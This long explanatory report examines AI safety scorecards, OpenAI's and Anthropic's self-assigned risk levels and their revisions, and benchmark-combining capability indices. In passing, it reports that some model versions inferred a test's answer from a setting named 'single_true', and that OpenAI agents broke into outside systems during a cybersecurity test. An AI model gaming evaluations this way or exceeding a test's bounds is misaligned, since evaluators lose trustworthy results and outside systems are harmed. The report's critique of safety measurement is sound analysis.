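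Anthropic's fall is more clearly linked to a policy change. Days before it released its Claude 4 models, the company removed a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place by the time it released models that capable. The two criteria closest to this change cover the security measures a company specifies and the level of security it requires. Under the published weights, they make up about 3.5% of the total, so dropping from 75% to 50% on both would lower the total by about 0.9 points. If Anthropic lost much more than a point, most of the loss probably came from the new method or from other changes to its policy.

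SaferAI told TIME that its more detailed method accounted for some of the differences, but it didn't say how much of each fall in score came from that change. It could estimate this by scoring the October 2024 frameworks on the 2025 criteria. Until it does, the claim that Google DeepMind's risk management got worse between the two rounds has little support. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the 2024 round as the same analysis, which could lead readers to conclude that it did get worse.

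The score increases among the lowest-rated companies are easier to believe. Rating companies only on their frameworks should have lowered the score of a company without one, but xAI and Meta both published frameworks in February 2025, between the two rounds, so they now had something to score.

### How much a point means

SaferAI has promised to keep its method fixed from now on, and the scores changed little between July 2025 and the paper, which suggests that it has. According to the paper, only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the analysis, yet Anthropic and Meta each lost a point. Rounding and revised judgements may together explain those losses, so the scores are not precise enough for a one-point change to be evidence about a company.

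The paper's main table and its discussion give different governance scores, probably because the discussion uses figures from an earlier round of scoring. OpenAI has 35% in the table and 39% in the discussion, while G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, has 38% and 42%. A four-point difference in one dimension changes the overall score by one point.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, is too small to mean much, because a scorer who moves a company from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) on the two heaviest criteria adds 1.25 points to its total.

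xAI's two-point fall has better support because the paper compares the old and new texts. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside testers examine its safeguards. By August it said only that it might give some of them unredacted publications, and in several other places "would" had become "may".

The paper also documents five ways in which Google DeepMind's framework weakened. For instance, the company stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions and dropped a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The framework's overall score stayed at 20%, possibly because gains elsewhere in the new version offset these losses. Readers can't tell from the total which commitments a company weakened and which it strengthened.

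A much larger change would also have little effect on the total. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors carried on. SaferAI had given the earlier policy 50% on halting development, and losing all of that credit would lower Anthropic's total by 1.6 points. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4, which has a section on external review that might raise the score. The 34% score is for version 2.2, from May 2025, so by late 2026 it is a score for an old document.

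The summary figures also depend on which companies SaferAI assesses. The median for the five companies in the table was 22% in July 2025 and 21% in the paper, but the paper's headline median of 18% covers all 12 companies it assessed. Those 12 had published a framework, as they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others had made the same promise but had not published one, and counting them as zeros would lower the median to 13.5%.

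### The peer ceiling

SaferAI derived its criteria from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which took decades to develop it. A score of 34% could therefore mean that Anthropic is careless or that nobody yet knows how to do better. The paper's "peer ceiling" helps to separate these explanations. It is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best-scoring text on every criterion from whichever company wrote it. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢⱼ is company j's score on it, then

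company j's score = Σ wᵢsᵢⱼ

peer ceiling = Σ wᵢ × (the highest sᵢⱼ of any company)

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34%** | **54%** |

The paper also gives the overall ceiling as 51% in its discussion and conclusion, and the ceiling for analysing risks as 28%. Both figures come from treating OpenAI's score for analysing risks, the highest of any single company, as the ceiling. Averaging that 28% with the other three ceilings gives 51%. The detailed criteria support a ceiling of 39% for analysing risks, which makes the overall ceiling 54%.

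The correction also affects the paper's suggestion that companies could improve their governance by adopting existing practices, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented. With a ceiling of 28%, the gap between the ceiling and the median is only 11 points in risk analysis, against 55 in governance. With the correct ceiling, the gap in risk analysis doubles to 22 points. That is still the smallest of the four gaps, but it means companies have more existing practice to copy in risk analysis than the paper implies.

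The median company scores 20% on governance, well below the ceiling of 75% that the practices its competitors have already written down would together earn. The newness of the field is a poor excuse for lacking a risk committee when another AI company has one.

But the best text on a criterion may be an ambitious promise that the company never has to carry out, because its models are less capable than the leaders'. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that lead in AI capability. Taking the highest of 12 imprecise scores also favours any score that the scorers set too generously, so the ceiling is probably somewhat too high.

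SaferAI also has a stake in one of the sources because it helped G42 write its framework, as the paper discloses. G42 came third overall. It scored 90% for having a management risk committee, while the next best company scored 25%. G42's score on that item alone raises the overall ceiling by about one point.

The ceiling is less useful for tracking companies over time, because adding a company can raise it but can't lower it. Anthropic now scores 63% of the ceiling (34 ÷ 54), and that share would fall if a newcomer's policy had just one clause better than any existing one. SaferAI sensibly scores companies against its fixed criteria and reports the ceiling separately.

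### AI Lab Watch after its author stopped

AI Lab Watch was also a weighted scorecard with a percentage for each company. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's figure for Google DeepMind is also 20%, but this is a coincidence because the two percentages measure different things on different scales.

Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. Even if a rebuild improves every question, readers can't tell from the scores whether a company has improved unless the author scores the same companies on both versions at the same date. Stein-Perlman himself had doubts about the numbers. Rough numbers are still better than none for a reader who wants to know whether Meta does far less than Google DeepMind, but they don't justify reading much into small gaps or into a change from the old scorecard to the new.

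A scorecard with one author avoids some of the problems of a panel, since nobody joins or leaves and one person applies the same standards to every company. But the series ends when that person moves on. A successor could reuse the weights but would find it much harder to reproduce the judgement behind the scores.

AI Lab Watch has not been maintained since September 2025, but its scores remain online. It has the opposite problem from drift, because its method stays the same while the companies change. SaferAI's paper compared its own results with those scores in March 2026. By then xAI and Google DeepMind had new frameworks, and Anthropic had replaced its pause commitment. An abandoned scorecard is still a usable record of the companies as of its last update, provided that everyone who cites it gives that date.

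SaferAI handled the break in its own series better in one respect, by keeping the 2024 ratings online as a separate "legacy" version so that readers can tell which method produced them.

### Why agreement among the scorecards proves less than it seems

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute released their 2025 ratings on the same day in July, and TIME reported them as two studies. They agreed on the main points, ranking Anthropic first and OpenAI second and rating no company good enough. A reader could easily take one study as confirmation of the other.

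The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's criteria for one domain and AI Lab Watch's research list for another, so neither is independent of the institute's scorecard. If SaferAI's criteria omit something important about a framework, the institute's reviewers are likely to miss it too. All three scorecards also depend on what companies choose to publish, so a misleading document could distort all of them.

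A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of another opinion. Suppose that n ratings have errors of similar size and that the correlation between any two ratings' errors is r. Averaging them is then as informative as averaging this many independent ratings:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three ratings count as three independent ratings if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, they count as 1.5, and if r is 1, they count as one. Nobody has estimated r for these scorecards, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many independent ratings their agreement represents.

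The direct borrowing is limited to two of the institute's six domains, which make up a third of the overall grade, and the reviewers still judge the evidence themselves. The institute and SaferAI also rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders, partly because Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models could cause harm.

The institute could test how much its agreement with SaferAI depends on the shared criteria by ranking companies on the other four domains alone. On those four, Anthropic's December 2025 average would have been 3.04 instead of 2.67. If every company's average were recalculated this way and the order stayed the same, the shared criteria could not be the reason the two rankings agree.

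## The risk levels AI companies assign to their own models

Several AI companies rate the danger of their own models and publish the results. OpenAI rates models "High" or "Critical" in particular fields, such as biology, and Anthropic has used numbered AI Safety Levels since 2023. When a company decides that a model has reached one of these levels, its safety framework requires specific protections, whereas a poor score from an outside body like SaferAI doesn't oblige anyone to act.

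Both companies have kept the names of their risk levels but changed the definitions, so the same name can mean different things in two reports a year apart.

### From test results to a level

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example of how a company assigns a risk level to its own model. Staff first work out how a model could help to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They then define the ability a model would need to do this, called a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is rated High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

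OpenAI can't safely test that ability directly, so it uses substitutes. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for High in biology:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
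| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model may know an answer it declines to give. With this adjustment, Astra passes three thresholds instead of two. The adjustment also raises scores when OpenAI trains a model to refuse more often, and the company attributes most of the large jumps on some tests to that training.

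OpenAI's leaders decide a model's risk level after an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation. They do this without a fixed formula for converting a result such as three passes out of four into a level. They treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and OpenAI says laboratory studies with people could still change that conclusion.

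The tests for a risk level stop being useful sooner than its definition does. OpenAI may retire two of the four tests because models now score too high for the results to be informative. It has already replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology. In one of the tests it replaced, the model had to pick the only working protein design out of five without being told that only one worked. Some versions of the model inferred this from a software setting whose name included "single_true".

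Critical can keep its meaning when a test is replaced, because the tests are signs of a capability and not parts of it. But the new passing scores have to be about as demanding as the old ones. OpenAI set them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, which it says was difficult. It also gave some of the current tests to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the test OpenAI kept, Sol scored 0.53 against a passing score of 0.60. On two of the new ones, it scored 0.30 against 0.60 and 0.43 against 0.75. Astra also fell short on all of them, so there is no sign that the new tests changed either model's level.

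### What "High" meant in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each had four levels, from low to critical, and OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

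Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the company could not release a model that was still rated High after safeguards. In April 2025 it dropped the low and medium levels and stopped giving models a separate rating after safeguards. High and Critical now describe what a model can do, and OpenAI can release a High model once it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. In a 2026 system card, for example, OpenAI gives a High rating to a model it has released with safeguards.

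The definitions changed as well. Applying both versions to the same abilities gives these results:

| What a model can do | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts create a known biological threat | Medium | Below High |
| Help people with basic training create one | High | High |
| Help anyone at all create one | Critical | High |
| Help an expert develop a new but weak biological threat | High | Below High |
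| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
| Survive and copy itself in the wild, paying its own way | Critical | No level |
| Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests | Critical | No level |

OpenAI moved self-replication, long-range autonomy, and nuclear and radiological threats into "research categories", which have no levels. It kept AI self-improvement, formerly part of autonomy, as a tracked category and moved persuasion out of the framework.

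OpenAI said it now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. The criteria are reasonable for deciding what to test, but they allow OpenAI to stop tracking a danger because nobody knows how to measure it.

OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they played no part in its operations. The old boundary between medium and high survives as the High threshold, but the lower levels also gave outsiders some warning. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks, notes that OpenAI's o1-preview reached medium because it could help experts plan known biological threats. Under the 2025 rules, o1-preview would be classified only as below High, the same as a model with no knowledge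 of biology.

The newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to the removal of persuasion as a risk category, arguing that OpenAI remains responsible even if society also has to respond. The objection is weak at the bottom of the old scale, where "medium" meant writing about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. It is much stronger at the top, because a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests could plausibly cause severe harm.

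### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that it had. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

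The 2025 rules required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in AI Lab Watch's newsletter, noted at the time that OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But OpenAI was still planning that update when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), 11 days after the warning about Astra.

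The risk level still changed what OpenAI did. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, monitored all of the model's tool use and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Some of the delay occurred because OpenAI had paused certain training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity test, an episode known as the Hugging Face incident. Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the company halted development in the sense its rules required.

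### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more often:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels (ASLs) describe both models and safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | ASLs describe only safeguards; tests fixed in advance disappear; AI research becomes a threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The AI research threshold splits in two; a threshold for state weapons programmes joins the list |
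| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause and the predefined higher ASLs disappear; AI research has one threshold again |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons |

Version 1.0 included a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the point at which they would become dangerous. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that it finished one round of testing three days late. Version 2.0 replaced the buffer with informal estimates and extended the testing interval from three months to six.

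Anthropic had relaxed two rules that it had failed to meet. Its explanation for dropping the buffer is still plausible, because it lacked the methods to predict the margin with confidence, and any exact number would have been more precise than the tests justified. But outsiders can check a fixed margin more easily than an informal estimate.

The meaning of an AI Safety Level (ASL) also changed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it was still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The label "ASL-3" therefore described the model's safeguards, but not whether the model was dangerous enough to need them.

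Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the levels also no longer reliably rise with risk, so a considerably more dangerous model could keep the same label. Under version 2.1, a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. The nearest equivalent in version 3.4 is a model that can replace rare experts in developing novel weapons. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, covering more uses.

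The ratings of individual models make sense only beside the rules in force at the time:

| Model | Rules in force | Company's rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | OpenAI, 2023 | Medium for biological threats |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic, 2.2 | ASL-3 safeguards, threshold undecided |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Anthropic, 2.2 | Below the first AI research threshold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | OpenAI, 2025 | High in cybersecurity |
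| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI, 2025 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology, below High in self-improvement |

The Opus 4.6 rating is the most awkward for Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company said that the model had not crossed the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It also said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

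The replacement threshold was much higher, requiring AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If AI tools made research dramatically faster but other causes slowed it by as much, the second condition would not be met. So the same model could be above or below the threshold depending on what else was happening in the industry.

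Anthropic continued work that the old threshold required. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 of its policy added high-stakes sabotage as a risk category and introduced regular Risk Reports covering all of the company's public models. But readers can no longer tell from the policy's thresholds when a model can do a junior researcher's job.

### The promise to pause

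In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that language in version 3.0. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation.

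The old promise had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could consider loosening them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But a commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never said the promise depended on what other companies did, and called the change "massive".

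In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) accept much of Anthropic's reasoning. They already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it a reason not to announce that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force a very costly pause.

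That is a weakness of any level a company assigns to its own models. But removing the costly action makes the level less useful for deciding whether to continue. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. In other cases it may still pause, but its policy doesn't require it to.

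### Levels that depend on competitors

Other companies besides Anthropic also take their rivals' safeguards into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of 13 frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the extra risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

OpenAI added such a clause in 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. It must first confirm the facts, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully and announce the change, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could lower its figure to 60%, provided it met the other conditions. Its model would still be "High", because the label describes what the model can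 do, but 40 times as many dangerous requests would succeed.

Meta's definition goes further by making the comparison part of the threshold. A model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would reach the threshold, because each model could replace the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

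With a fixed baseline, a rival's release can't make a new model look less dangerous. OpenAI, for example, compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. Moving the baseline has the same effect as rescaling an index around each year's best and worst performers.

The companies argue that one developer's strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can use a similar model elsewhere. Williams and colleagues reply that criminals may not know about the other model, may find it hard to use, or may gain more from using both. Accidents could also increase as more people use poorly protected models. A company would have to assess a rival's model and safeguards from incomplete information, and companies struggle to assess even their own.

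Small increases can also add up. If each decision to weaken safeguards raises total risk by a fraction g, then after n decisions the original risk R₀ becomes

R = R₀(1 + g)ⁿ

If each decision raised the total by a hypothetical 5%, one decision by each of six companies would raise it by 34%. Three such rounds would raise it by 141%, although no company would have accepted an increase of more than 5% at a time.

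Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring the company to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when the absolute risk is significant, even if Anthropic's own contribution is relatively small. If the comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

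### Better rules or moved goalposts

Both companies say they revise their frameworks because they understand the threats better and because tests become outdated. Critics suspect the companies are making the rules easier to meet. According to the newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

A company often discovers that a definition is vague only when a model comes close to meeting it, which is also when the company has the strongest motive to raise the threshold. The timing of a change therefore can't show by itself whether the company meant to clarify the definition or to raise the threshold.

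Rating the same models under both sets of rules would be better evidence. For Astra in cybersecurity, this would probably favour OpenAI. In 2023, one route to Critical required a model to exploit flaws "across all software projects", whereas the 2025 wording requires it to exploit flaws in many hardened critical systems. The published evidence fits the newer wording much better. The other route, carrying out novel attacks from a general instruction, hardly changed. OpenAI's revision may therefore have led it to apply its strictest rules to a model it would once have rated only High.

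Anthropic could run the same check by reporting whether each new Claude model crosses the AI research threshold that the company abandoned in February 2026. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the current one, the revision removed a requirement that would have applied to that model. That would show what the company gained from the change, though it would not prove a bad motive.

Change logs help if they include reasons. In its log for version 3.4, Anthropic explains at length why the AI research threshold needed new wording. For version 3.0, a far larger revision, Anthropic's log entry only describes the change as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks.

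### Legal reliance on the frameworks

These definitions now matter in law because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe the thresholds they use to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities, and follow the framework. The companies still choose the thresholds. Very high thresholds are easier to comply with, and a company can change what the law requires of it by revising them.

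Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the Code's requirement that signatories define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so if it used its current levels as tiers under the Code, it would need a new one for Astra in cybersecurity. Williams and colleagues think the Code lets a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how to protect it from theft, but find it less clear whether the same applies to safeguards against harmful use.

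Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. It can therefore change its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gets most of the public attention, without changing the document that regulators use.

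## Capability indices that combine many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, such as exam questions or software bugs to repair. Benchmarks become less useful over time, as some of OpenAI's biology tests did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Tracking AI capability for longer requires combining old benchmarks with new ones.

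The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps old benchmarks and uses statistics to place them on the same scale as new ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis instead releases its Intelligence Index in numbered versions, removing tests that have become too easy and adding harder ones. The index reached version 5 in October 2026.

### How Epoch joins benchmarks

The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has one number, its capability C, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score is

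expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last two rows apply the same formula to stronger models.

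| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 175 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates models very well between 140 and 150 on the capability index. Between 165 and 175 it is saturated, because a ten-point gain on the index adds less than two percentage points to the ARC-AGI score. WeirdML stays useful for longer but is worse at telling similar models apart.

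Epoch's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the collected scores at once. It can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

Suppose that model X took only an easy benchmark and scored 60%, and model Y took only a hard one and scored 50%. The raw scores put X ahead. A third model, Z, took both and scored 80% and 30%. If s is a score, rearranging the formula gives

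C − D = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ α

With an invented slope of 0.1 for both benchmarks, the results are:

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Capability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Easy | 60% | +4.1 |
| Z | Easy | 80% | +13.9 |
| Z | Hard | 30% | −8.5 |
| Y | Hard | 50% | 0 |

Z is 9.8 points above X, and Y is 8.5 points above Z, so Y is 18.3 points above X. The formula also predicts that Y would score about 90% on the easy benchmark and X about 14% on the hard one. Anyone with access to the models could check these predictions.

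The comparison between X and Y depends on Z. If Z had seen the hard questions in training and scored 50% on them, it would appear level with Y, and Y's lead over X would shrink to 9.8 points, even though X's and Y's scores had not changed. One distorted score matters much less in the real index, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch also needs that many results to estimate the slopes, which are given in the example.

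Before fitting, Epoch adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and faulty questions. It found errors in 43% of the questions in the main part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so it treats 57% as the maximum on the old version. A raw score of 40% then counts as about 70%.

### Fixing the scale

The formula uses only the gap between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water.

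*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, gave WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and advises readers to compare models. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whether a model starts at 100 or 140.

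The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This is a fair objection to claims about speed, such as "twice as fast", which depend partly on Epoch's choice of formula because a different curve would space the models differently. The choice of formula affects the order of the models much less.

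Epoch has tried to give the points a practical meaning. When it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. But METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks, so a close match between them and the index is no longer independent evidence for the index.

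### Why old scores change

Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. It publishes the average and a 90% interval. These scores come from its data of 1 September 2026, when it still estimated the intervals by refitting the index to random resamples of the data:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
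| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch fixed the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals tend to widen with distance from these two models. GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5's is 6.4 points wide. The newest models' scores are therefore less certain than those of models from a year earlier. Fable 5's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-5.5 Pro is far too small to show which is more capable.

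Adding data can also change a model's score even if nobody has retested the model, because Epoch AI fits all the results together. o3-pro fell from 148.75 in an earlier Epoch table to 147.51 in September 2026, and Grok 4 fell from 147.42 to 146.91. Ho and colleagues describe one reason to expect such revisions. When most models fail a new benchmark, the fit tends to overestimate its difficulty, and later results from stronger models can correct that estimate.

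Changes in method can matter more. Epoch used to score a model separately at each setting, such as high or medium reasoning effort. Aigazine reported that in 2026 Epoch began using a model's best result on each benchmark across all settings. GPT-5 nano scored 138.8 at high effort in an older table and 141.1 in September, though new test results may explain part of the rise.

Epoch recalculates the whole series with each update, so scores downloaded on the same day share a scale, but scores copied from articles published months apart may not. The Transparency Index's earlier scores were not recalculated when its questions changed in 2025.

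### The current frontier

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year.

In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

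The September trend predicted a score of about 168 for a frontier model released in mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range, which could mean that progress has sped up again or that revisions to the index have raised scores. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 by November, and Epoch changed its statistical method at some point after 1 September. If these revisions raised all the top scores by three points, Fable 5.2 would have about 171 on the September scale, well inside the predicted range. New results for Astra alone could also explain its rise, in which case Fable 5.2's score would still be surprisingly high. Refitting the trend to current data would show which explanation is right.

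The evidence for the earlier acceleration has a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress almost doubled around April 2024. But when they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend the method only as a prompt for further investigation. *General capability* adds that people choose benchmarks in response to the models available at the time, and cites the 2024 acceleration as an example of this problem.

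### Artificial Analysis replaces the tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, like most of the indices in earlier sections. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a full version history:

| Version | Entered | Left | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 to 3.0, August–September 2025 | IFBench (following instructions), AIME 2025 (contest mathematics), AA-LCR (long documents), Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | Changed in each version |
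| 4.0, January 2026 | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (knowledge and false answers), CritPt (physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | Four categories at 25% each |
| 4.1, June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | The versions these replaced, IFBench | Agents 34%, coding 24%, scientific reasoning 24%, general 18% |
| 4.2, September 2026 | AA-Briefcase (long business projects), GDP.pdf (professional documents) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | New tests receive 25% in total |
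| 4.3, September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA (business software), Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Unchanged |
| 5.0, October 2026 | HLE-Diamond (expert questions), Terminal-Bench-Science, FrontierCode 2.0, a harder CritPt | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the old CritPt | Four categories at 25% each |

Versions 4.0 and 5.0 both give four categories 25% each, but they share no test in exactly the same form. AA-Omniscience appears in both, but version 5.0 uses an upgraded version of it. Even the tests unchanged since the last release of version 4 account for only 35% of the version 5.0 total.

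DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 of the index as a move from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the new tests in version 4.1 are more realistic and "better separate frontier models". The company later brought forward some of the changes planned for version 5, arguing that each was justified on its own. Gradual releases make breaks in the index smaller but more frequent.

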